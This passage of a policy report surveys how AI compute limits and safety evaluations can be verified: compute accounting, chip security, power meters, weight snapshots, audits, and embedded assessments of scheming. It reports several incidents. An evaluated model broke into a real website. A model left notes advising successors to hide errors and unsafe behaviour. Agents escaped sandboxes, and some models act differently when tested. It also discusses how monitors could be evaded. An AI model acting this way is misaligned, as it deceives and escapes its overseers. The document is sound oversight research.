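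The model-based count requires the developer to disclose the number of parameters and tokens, which are among its more valuable secrets. The chip-based count requires the type and number of chips, the hours they ran and their utilisation. These figures reveal less about the model's design, but they show roughly what the developer spent and how efficiently its engineers used the chips.

Chip records are better evidence when someone other than the developer, such as a cloud provider, holds them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's compute with the chip-based formula and report it twice a year to accredited auditors or the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Providers would support the reports with billing and utilisation records. Utilisation is the weak point, because an invoice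 shows how long a customer rented the chips but not how much of their computing capacity it used. An outsider who knew only Llama's chip-hours could conclude that the total was at most 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold, although the real total was less than half the threshold.

### What belongs in the total

Both formulas assume a single training run that starts from scratch and ends in a finished model. Developers increasingly work in other ways, so a reporting rule has to specify what to count.

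Reused models are the simplest case. Suppose a company takes the published weights of Llama 3.1 405B and trains them further with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The company itself used less than 10^25 FLOP, but the resulting model took about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If a rule counted only new compute, a developer could exploit it by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that a known generator produced from a short seed, so that a verifier can reproduce the starting point. A company that honestly builds on someone else's model could not meet that requirement, so it would need to show the earlier model's history instead.

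Synthetic data is text or other material generated by a model. The 6ND formula counts the compute used to train on this data but not the compute used to generate it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating a trillion tokens with a model of Llama's size takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a fiftieth of the original training run. But developers often filter such data heavily. If a developer kept only one token in twenty, ending up with a trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to pass the EU threshold on its own.

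Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, raises the same difficulty within a single run. If the model generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter and training takes six, so leaving out generation would miss more than three-quarters of the total. The chip-based count includes generation and training, but the same utilisation figure may not apply to both. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software.

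Failed runs add nothing to the finished model, so it seems reasonable to leave them out of that model's compute total. A verifier still needs to know about them. Otherwise it cannot account for all the chips' use, and a developer could hide a successful run by calling it a failure.

Distributed training splits a run between sites, and each site's operator may see only a fraction of the total compute. If three cloud providers each supply 4 × 10^24 FLOP, none of them sees a customer use more than 10^25 FLOP, but the run totals 1.2 × 10^25. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore concludes that providers would probably need a way to share customer information with each other. Cloud providers compete with each other, and some develop AI themselves, so a neutral body would probably have to add up the figures.

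### Declared and undeclared use

Agreement between the two counts is good evidence about a declared run, but not about undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues break the two tasks, checking declared compute and looking for undeclared compute, into four questions:

- Did the developer carry out the declared job as described?
- Did that job comply with the rules?
- Did known data centres run any other large job?
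- Are there large clusters of chips that nobody declared?

A developer that wants to cheat will target the check it is most likely to get past, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. The developer could also combine violations that are too small to detect separately, such as by running half of a forbidden job in a declared data centre and half in a hidden one. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the level the overall rule allows.

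The main way to look for undeclared jobs in a known data centre is compute accounting. The verifier adds up the chip-hours available, subtracts the hours that verified jobs explain, and asks whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden run. One version assumes that declared jobs ran efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

For Llama 3.1 405B, a verifier that assumed 43 per cent utilisation would find that the declared 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP accounted for about 24.8 million of the 30.84 million chip-hours. The other 6 million hours could have performed a further 9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost enough to reach the EU threshold. There is no reason to think that Meta hid anything, but a verifier could not tell from the gap alone whether it came from ordinary inefficiency or a concealed run. The gap also grows with the size of the declared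 run.

A lower utilisation estimate would produce fewer false alarms but give a dishonest developer more room to hide compute. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating what utilisation developers can achieve in practice, and perhaps helping less efficient developers reach that level. That help would amount to a transfer of technology if it were given between rival countries.

### Six layers of evidence

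Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, or "layers", each of which could in principle be enough on its own to answer all four questions. Three depend on hardware and three on people. A verification body would want to use several at once, because evidence from one might reveal an attempt to evade another.

#### Security features in the chips

The first layer uses the AI chips themselves to record what they run, which gives a more direct view of the computation than any other layer. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then log each job and sign a certificate stating which code and data produced which model, a form of hardware attestation.

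Chip makers already sell versions of these features, but researchers have broken many of them, sometimes with little money. Baker and colleagues cite Intel figures showing 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind. The developer has the chips in its own building, with plenty of opportunity to tamper with them. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

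This layer can leak very little if everything works, because the analysis can run inside a secure enclave that releases only a pass or a fail. But the logs concern the developer's most valuable secrets, and a security failure could expose them.

#### Network taps

In the second layer, devices copy some of the data passing between chips or servers. The verifier compares this traffic with what the declared job should have produced. An undeclared training run would also have to send data between chips, so it would be hard to disguise if the devices covered every connection.

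Tapping individual chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced and proprietary hardware in the data centre. Taps between servers are easier to build but miss the traffic inside each server. Data between servers can still flow at about 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the device has to sample or analyse the data as it arrives. Baker and colleagues describe the analysis as an unsolved problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. This would help with known data centres, but the paper treats undeclared hardware as out of scope.

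Network taps could leak a great deal, because the traffic may include weights and training data. If the developer encrypts the traffic, the verifier needs some access to the key. Both parties would therefore have to inspect the devices, keep them off the internet and limit what leaves the site.

#### Power meters and other sensors

The third layer infers a chip's activity from physical measurements such as electricity use or heat. A meter on the power cable doesn't depend on the developer's software and could work with existing chips. But heavy computing of any kind uses a lot of power, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. Software that combined power readings with measurements such as network traffic and memory use identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy on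 one dataset, but accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across providers.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, estimate how much computing a developer could hide from a perfect power meter. The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. It depends on the numbers the chip multiplies, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. The developer can therefore run its declared job cheaply, let the verifier assume that it ran expensively, and spend the saved energy on hidden work. As a share of the machine's capacity for declared work, the hidden compute that energy readings cannot exclude is

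h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔE ÷ (r_hidden × C_max).

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared job uses, and r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation. r_hidden is the lowest possible energy use per hidden operation, ΔE is the uncertainty about energy used for overheads such as cooling, and C_max is the machine's total capacity for declared work. A machine doing more declared work can hide more undeclared work, because the verifier is uncertain about a larger amount of energy.

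Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared job leaves free. This limit is looser if the chips perform hidden operations in a faster number format. An Nvidia A100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If the declared 16-bit job takes half the available time, the machine can perform as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could have performed 16-bit operations in the whole period. The final bound on hidden work is the smaller of the energy and time limits.

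Using measurements from A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case a verifier using the meter could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. This upper bound is deliberately cautious, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Giving the verifier extra powers, such as re-running the declared job under known conditions, reduced the bound to 0.059 at best. Even then, in a data centre that could perform 10^27 FLOP over the period, the hidden work could reach 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than it took to train Llama 3.1 405B.

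Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, got much better results on the easier question of whether a chip was training at all. He recorded 23.4 hours of a chip's electric current and taught a program to recognise idling and inference (running a finished model). The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the program detected all 188 episodes of training, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

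This could suit a site whose operator had promised to do no training, but it would be less suitable for a developer with a large declared run, where training is permitted. False alarms could also be a problem at scale. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if 10,000 sensors each raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,000 an hour. Kimpson also found that a developer could defeat the monitor by secretly training during the initial recording, because the program would then treat training as normal.

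A power reading reveals less than a copy of network traffic, but it can still expose information about a model. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture and training settings from a chip's magnetic signals or its memory traffic. More detailed sensor readings make a declaration easier to check but may also reveal more about the model.

#### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

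The last three layers rely on the number of people who would know about a violation. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, not including many of the people who build data centres or supply parts.

The fourth layer is a whistleblower programme for the developer's staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers routinely send employees to an office that the verifier controls, so that an employee with something to report doesn't stand out. Staff could read the relevant parts of the company's declaration there and say whether anything was wrong. An engineer who knew nothing of a hidden training run might still notice that the declaration gave the wrong number of chips for the site where she worked. Legal protection and financial rewards would also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

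The fifth layer is interviews, which also cover staff who don't want to report anything. Inspectors question staff separately and look for inconsistencies. As with whistleblowers, the developer and the verifier can agree in advance which subjects are in scope, so that staff don't reveal unrelated secrets.

Both methods could start soon because they need little new technology, but their reliability is harder to judge. A government determined to cheat could limit knowledge of the cheating to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and that group could be even smaller if AI systems took over engineering work. Employees may also disclose more than the verifier needs, by accident or under pressure.

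National intelligence agencies provide the sixth layer, through informants, intercepted communications and hacking. They don't need the developer's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. But no agreement limits what these agencies collect, so the developer can't control what leaks. An agency may also refuse to show its evidence, leaving other countries to decide whether to believe it.

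Baker and colleagues judge that the three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a developer could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. An inspection body would therefore depend heavily on staff and records for the next few years.

### Locating chips and ruling out a large run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, studied two of these tasks in more detail in its report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. MIRI is more optimistic about finding the chips than about confirming that they are not carrying out a large training run.

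Inspectors could locate chips with existing methods by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. Alternatively, each chip could exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly how far the chip is from each server. This second method requires new chips or an additional processor, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

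Secrecy also affects the choice between on-site and remote checks. An on-site inspector learns the data centre's exact location and could notice its layout and equipment, while a remote signal can reveal only the general area. A government that considers its data centres military assets might prefer remote checks, but these are currently easier to cheat.

MIRI's report favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so tracking can start at a few places. Hidden data centres may be hard to find, and developers can split training across several modest sites instead of using one large one.

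To confirm that known chips are not training a large model, the verifier first excludes facilities that couldn't support such a run. This is risky because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train a model together. Operators of the remaining sites keep a register of every job, and the verifier re-runs samples of those jobs on a neutral computer. The verifier then checks whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

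Suppose a site runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days, a total of 216 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. If the verifier can explain 90 per cent of the site's hours, the remaining 21.6 million are too few for that run, and the site passes. They would still be enough for three runs of 10^25 FLOP. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to explain about 97 per cent of the hours, which seems more than the Llama figures would support.

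One option in MIRI's report avoids most of this accounting by making large training runs impractical. Inspectors could group chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The sets could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates that training requires. The verifier would need physical access to check the cables but would not need to see any code. The developer would give up some flexibility rather than its secrets, and the arrangement would suit a site that only serves customers.

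### Shavit's weight snapshots

Much of this work builds on a scheme that Shavit proposed in 2023. It was meant to let inspectors examine a chip months after training and establish which run it had been used for, without seeing the developer's model or data. The scheme depends on hash commitments. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, so a developer that hands over a hash today cannot alter the file later without being caught.

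The scheme has four steps.

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly halts the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It stores a hash of this snapshot where the developer cannot change it, and the developer keeps the snapshot.
2. For every training run, the developer keeps a transcript consisting of the data in order, the settings and copies of the weights from along the way. The verifier receives hashes of the transcript.
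3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect the stored hashes.
4. The developer identifies the transcript behind each snapshot. On a neutral computer that both parties trust, the verifier re-runs short sections of training and checks that the weights come out nearly the same.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. The transcript has to cover small training runs as well as large ones, because a fragment of weights doesn't show how large its run was. Inspectors need not enter the data centre, because the developer can remove the storage drives and send the sampled chips to a neutral site.

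A hash shows that a file has not changed since the developer committed to it, but the file may have been false from the start. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a small proof of concept, records hashes and signatures during training so that a verifier can later detect tampering with the model or data. This works if the system records the training accurately. Shavit's scheme is meant to work even if the developer is dishonest, by tying the transcript to snapshots from the chip.

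A developer might still be able to invent a false transcript that leads to a real snapshot. Shavit regarded this as an open problem, and researchers had already fooled earlier methods of proving how a model was trained. One defence is for the developer to commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot know what the snapshots will contain. In some reinforcement learning, the model generates the data during training, so the developer cannot commit to it in advance. This limitation matters more now than in 2023 because developers use far more reinforcement learning.

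Later researchers have revised several parts of the scheme. Shavit already doubted that a chip in the developer's hands could resist tampering, and relied on physical inspections to detect it. Baker and colleagues go further and move much of the monitoring to separate devices, whose supplier and design the verifier can choose. One reason is that the secure monitoring software needed to trust a chip's reports about itself does not yet exist, according to Kimpson and colleagues.

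The tests for false transcripts have also improved. Baker and colleagues describe newer tests that require the training data to be in random order, which defeats attacks that depend on arranging it carefully. Another test checks for signs that the model has memorised its most recent training data. These tests counter the known attacks, but only limited experiments support them, and someone may find a new attack. Baker and colleagues have also extended the approach from training to inference, which can use just as many chips.

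### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because finding one chip from a forbidden run is enough. If a share f of the chips on the register holds evidence of the run, and inspectors examine n chips at random, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a share f of the chips hold evidence of a training run and inspectors check n chips at random, the probability that none of the n holds evidence is (1 − f)^n. With f = 1 per cent and n = 300, the probability of finding at least one chip with evidence is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. For a large stock, this probability depends on the share of chips involved and hardly at all on the total. Inspectors would need about 300 checks whether the run used 1,000 of 100,000 chips or 10,000 of a million.

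Not every chip in the run will hold evidence, and Shavit's version of the formula allows for this. If chips record a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that trains for 30 days has a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one. This lowers the chance that 300 inspections find evidence of the run only slightly, to about 94 per cent.

Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. Shavit calculated that a verifier wanting a 90 per cent chance of detecting a year-long run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would need to sample about 60 chips a year from an owner with 100,000 H100s. A run of about 10^25 FLOP would require sampling 771. He also estimated the staff needed to catch a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere in the world within a month of its end. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year. That would take 232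 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The assumed number of chips may already be too low. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023, and at that rate it would ship 10 million in two and a half years. For a training run of fixed size, the number of inspections needed rises roughly in proportion to the total number of chips.

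All these figures assume that inspectors can choose chips at random from a complete register and reach any chip they choose. If a developer keeps the whole forbidden run on unregistered chips, f is zero and inspectors will find nothing, however many chips they examine. If nine-tenths of the chips used in the run are missing from the register, f falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and 300 inspections have only a 26 per cent chance of detecting the run. Inspectors would need about 3,000 inspections to get back to 95 per cent, but they could not tell this from their results.

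Poor access has a similar effect. A developer that can declare certain rooms off limits, or suggest which racks to visit, can keep the relevant chips out of the sample. If it has a few weeks' notice, it may be able to replace them. A developer can plausibly cite commercial secrecy to justify both restricting access and requiring notice, so if it refuses access to a chip, the verification body should record a failed inspection instead of choosing another chip. Shavit also thought that refusing to cooperate should count as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

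Completing the register is probably harder than carrying out the inspections. Shavit noted that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. He also expected to exempt some chips, such as those that run other scientific software, because nobody had a reliable way to tell that work from training. His scheme would then cover only the chips that the owner allows the verifier to monitor.

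## Checking that safety evaluations were done and support the developer's claims

When a developer promises to test a model for dangerous capabilities, it commits to running the tests, running them properly on the right model, drawing a sound conclusion and acting on it. A verification body can check each of these commitments separately. Some checks need little more than records, while others need nearly the same access as the developer's own staff.

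### Five questions about an evaluation

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Access the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer run the test? | A complete list of runs, with transcripts; a repeat of some of them | Test records and queries to the model |
| Did it test the model it later used? | Matching weights, settings and patterns of answers | The tested version and the version in use |
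| Did the model have a fair chance to show what it can do? | Results with safeguards off, good tools and many attempts | A version without safeguards, its written reasoning, and computing power |
| Do the results support the conclusion? | A pass mark set in advance; transcripts; the argument linking scores to risk | The developer's full safety argument and the staff who wrote it |
| Did the developer act on the results? | Release checklists, decision records, later changes to the model | Internal records and interviews |

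Transcripts are good evidence that a test took place, but a developer could run it many times and hand over only the results it liked. The verifier therefore needs a complete list of runs and should repeat a random sample of them. The scores needn't match exactly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The developer would have to explain any large difference. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who reproduce tests this way to be able to catch selective reporting.

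Sometimes the test that is run differs from the one the developer described. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an evaluation that an outside company ran for OpenAI. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did, and it broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The column recommends that evaluators record which version and settings they used, who approved them and what changed, so that they can later work out which results a fault affected.

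To show that it tested the right model, a developer can give the verifier a hash of the weights at the time of the test, which the verifier can check against the released weights. But the same weights can behave differently with other instructions, filters or tools. Brundage and colleagues also suggest statistical signatures, which a verifier could build by sending the same questions to the tested and released versions and comparing the patterns in their answers. They warn that a developer usually has many models at once. An auditor could be right that the main public product is safe and still miss a riskier version that the developer uses internally or built for one customer.

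An accurate result can still go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute describes an approach in which evaluators retest a model after major changes, such as connecting it to web search or letting customers fine-tune it. They would also retest when outsiders release new software that makes the model more capable, even if the developer has changed nothing.

A low score may mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that the testers didn't try very hard. If a model can complete a step in a cyberattack in 5 per cent of attempts, ten attempts have only a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and a 95 per cent chance takes about 60. Repeating tests costs money, and Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, mention agents that cost tens of thousands of dollars to evaluate on a single benchmark. A developer that limits an evaluator's computing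 power can therefore make its model look safer, even unintentionally.

Current methods are weakest at the step from results to conclusion. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from results about settings other than those tested. Chen and colleagues add that an evaluator has to read everything an agent did, because it may have reached the right answer by a shortcut. They also cite a trial by METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, in which people took longer to complete software tasks when they used AI tools, despite expectations that they would be faster. A verifier should at least ask what result the developer would have counted as a failure, and whether the developer decided this before seeing the scores.

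Checking whether the developer acted on the results takes less technical skill but more access to the company's internal decisions. The verifier needs to see who received the results, what they decided and whether anyone overrode an objection. OpenAI has agreed to some scrutiny of this kind. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), the research lab Transluce will assess whether the company's safety evaluations after training are sufficient. Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

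### Testing throughout development

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before public release. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (when an AI model secretly works against its developer's intentions), argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is inadequate. It points out that a model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by starting a deployment the company doesn't control or by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which a test of the model alone cannot assess. Apollo Research (2026) also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

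Apollo's main example is the July attack on Hugging Face. The problem arose in development, long before the final version, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Some legal duties have the same timing problem. The EU's Model Report, for instance, is not due until a model goes on the market, which may be after months of internal use. California's periodic summaries of risk from internal use cover some of that period, but the state has no clear way to check them.

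Many evaluators want assessments to start earlier and cover more. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for independent assessment of companies' training, deployment and oversight practices as well as their models.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) adds that evidence may disappear during training, which is another reason to look at earlier versions. A model might acquire a harmful goal and reveal it in its written reasoning, and later training might remove the signs but not the goal. Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure to follow. An intermediate version, or checkpoint, is therefore worth testing if the model was less careful about when to misbehave at that stage, or its reasoning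 was easier to follow.

Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training. It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside experiments, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access. Apollo also hopes to carry out these assessments itself. However, OpenAI has published a finding that supports the general case for assessing models during training. Its GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

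An assessment of a training run could include three kinds of work:

- Checkpoint tests. The developer can run the evaluator's tests on intermediate versions and return the transcripts, or let the evaluator query those versions directly. Direct queries are more useful because the evaluator can follow up on anything odd.
- Data inspections. The evaluator examines the training examples, the tasks the model attempted, what it did and how it scored. These records can show whether training actually rewarded bad behaviour, which a separate test cannot establish.
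- Process reviews. The developer shares a record of the problems it noticed during training and how it responded. If it repeatedly answered alarming reasoning by training on nicer-looking reasoning, it may have taught the model to hide the alarming kind.

Apollo also explains why some secrets are easier to protect than others. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own computers and limit how much an evaluator can copy. An algorithmic improvement may fit in a few sentences, and an evaluator can't forget it on request, so the developer has to rely on a nondisclosure agreement. Data inspections expose both kinds of secret, because evaluators can't interpret a model's attempts without knowing how the developer scores and filters them. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or small portions of new ones to limit the damage from a leak. Process reviews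 should be easier to arrange, since developers could share a partly redacted log.

Delay is less of an obstacle for tests done during training than for tests of the final version, because the earlier tests need not hold up the release.

### Testing a developer's claims

Assessors need to know what to look for as well as have access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. The developer would first have to make claims precise enough to check, which partly addresses Cotra's objection that companies make no such claims about loss of control.

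Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion that a developer should be able to make with confidence. Subversion means a model's attempts to undermine the measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control.

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
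3. The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo assess all four. A team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, according to the November announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

#### Working through the claim about training

Before an assessor can test the claim that training did not incentivise subversion, it has to establish which model and which period of training the claim covers, and which actions count as subversion. Disabling a monitor clearly counts, but ignoring an instruction to write a shorter answer presumably doesn't.

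Next, the assessor finds out what training rewarded. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that score above the average. Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times. In two attempts it disables a monitor, and both score 1. Of the six honest attempts, two score 1 and four score 0. The average is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, so training reinforces the two subversive attempts, and the claim is false for that task. To see this, the assessor needs the scores as well as the transcripts.

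One such case refutes the claim, but confirming it is much harder. If an assessor examines n randomly chosen attempts and finds no subversion, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Even if a sample of 300,000 attempts contained no subversion, the true rate could still be about one in 100,000, or 1,000 cases in a training run with 100 million attempts.

Nobody can read 300,000 long transcripts, so the assessor would have to use AI to pick out suspicious ones. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did this. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that the AI agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If the AI recognised only half of the subversive attempts, the upper limit would double to 6/n.

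A targeted search could work better than a random sample. Apollo's article on training runs suggests finding two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and examining the training data between them. The assessor could also read the developer's record of interventions to see whether engineers had noticed subversion and how they responded. The assessor can then report that it refuted the claim, that the claim held for the material it examined, or that it could not tell.

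The OpenAI agreement gives Apollo much of the evidence needed for these checks. UA.News reports that Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, as well as the results of reinforcement learning runs with rewards and any available reasoning, and that it can query intermediate checkpoints. But OpenAI must agree to the models and periods that Apollo examines. It may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, but Apollo can suggest candidates.

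These limits matter most if Apollo finds nothing, since finding rewarded subversion would refute the claim despite them. The 3/n calculation applies only to the set of attempts from which the assessor sampled at random. If OpenAI and Apollo agree to examine only one period of training, a clean result is weak evidence about the rest.

Claim-based assessment may also miss problems that nobody thought to make a claim about. METR's planned assessment is more open-ended. METR will choose its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and look for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. Mother Jones notes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones and Mowshowitz conclude that the November agreements fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

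### Four levels of assurance

A finding of no problems deserves more confidence if the assessor had more time, more access and less need to rely on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to describe these differences.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One system, usually for a few weeks, mainly through queries | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
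| 2: moderate | One or more systems and the company's practices, for months, with samples of logs, compute records and staff interviews | The company's test results were reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Any system or decision, over several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring or chips; collusion between several parties |
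| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records, chips and facilities, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company complied with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A level 1 audit can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, but the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. Level 2 is the lowest level at which the auditor reproduces the company's tests, confirms that the tested model matches the one in use, and compares release decisions with written policy. A body that wants to say a developer kept its testing commitment would therefore generally need at least a level 2 audit.

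Level 2 still leaves a large gap. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will have to take statements about compute largely on trust, so an auditor could confirm every evaluation on the developer's list without learning that another model existed.

Audits would cost little by the industry's standards. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

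Apollo's work at OpenAI resembles level 2 in its length and some of its access. But level 2 auditors assume that the areas they examine represent the whole company. That assumption is harder to justify when the company helps choose the areas and interviewees.

### METR's reviews of risk at AI companies

In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it disagreed with parts of the company's argument. This kind of review mainly checks whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, and doesn't by itself establish that the developer ran every test as described.

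In May 2026 METR published a broader assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the danger of "rogue deployment" by AI agents the companies use internally. The assessment period ran from 16 February to 16 March. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR, says METR had technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about their capabilities, alignment and control measures. METR gave each company a private report and published a joint one of more than 300 pages.

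METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could do some very long tasks on their own, such as recreating a complex program without seeing its source code, which could take a person weeks. METR also collected alignment incidents, including some where agents had broken out of sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. It plotted the incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it had knowingly exceeded the user's limits. The plot is more informative than a single safety score because it separates an agent that openly does too much from one that hides what it is doing.

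In the report, METR measured risk and did not certify that the companies had kept their commitments. It asked whether agents could cause serious harm, whether they would try, and how well the companies could control them. A company that had promised little could have kept all its promises and still received a poor assessment. But because METR examined company practices as well as models, its method is closer to what a verification body would need than model tests alone.

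METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although developers have given it free access to models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers' cooperation. METR says that redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### Joint testing by national institutes

Government institutes have tested models together through an international network founded in 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot that November. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to make up information not in a document it had been given.

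A larger exercise in early 2025 involved Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The testers translated a common set of harmful requests and put them to two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Human graders and an AI grader sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was safe. A difference between two countries' scores could therefore come from the model, the translation or the grading.

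A third exercise, in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents. It tested whether they would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Agents are harder to compare because they take many steps, and the software around the model can affect each one. An agent may also avoid a harmful act only because it failed at an earlier step, so a grader who looks only at the outcome could mistake incompetence for safety.

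The network published its methods and general findings, which other testers can use. The exercises measured models and compared testing methods, but none checked whether a developer had kept a commitment. The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so the institutes did not need to see any company's test records or release decisions.

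## Proving compliance without handing over the secret

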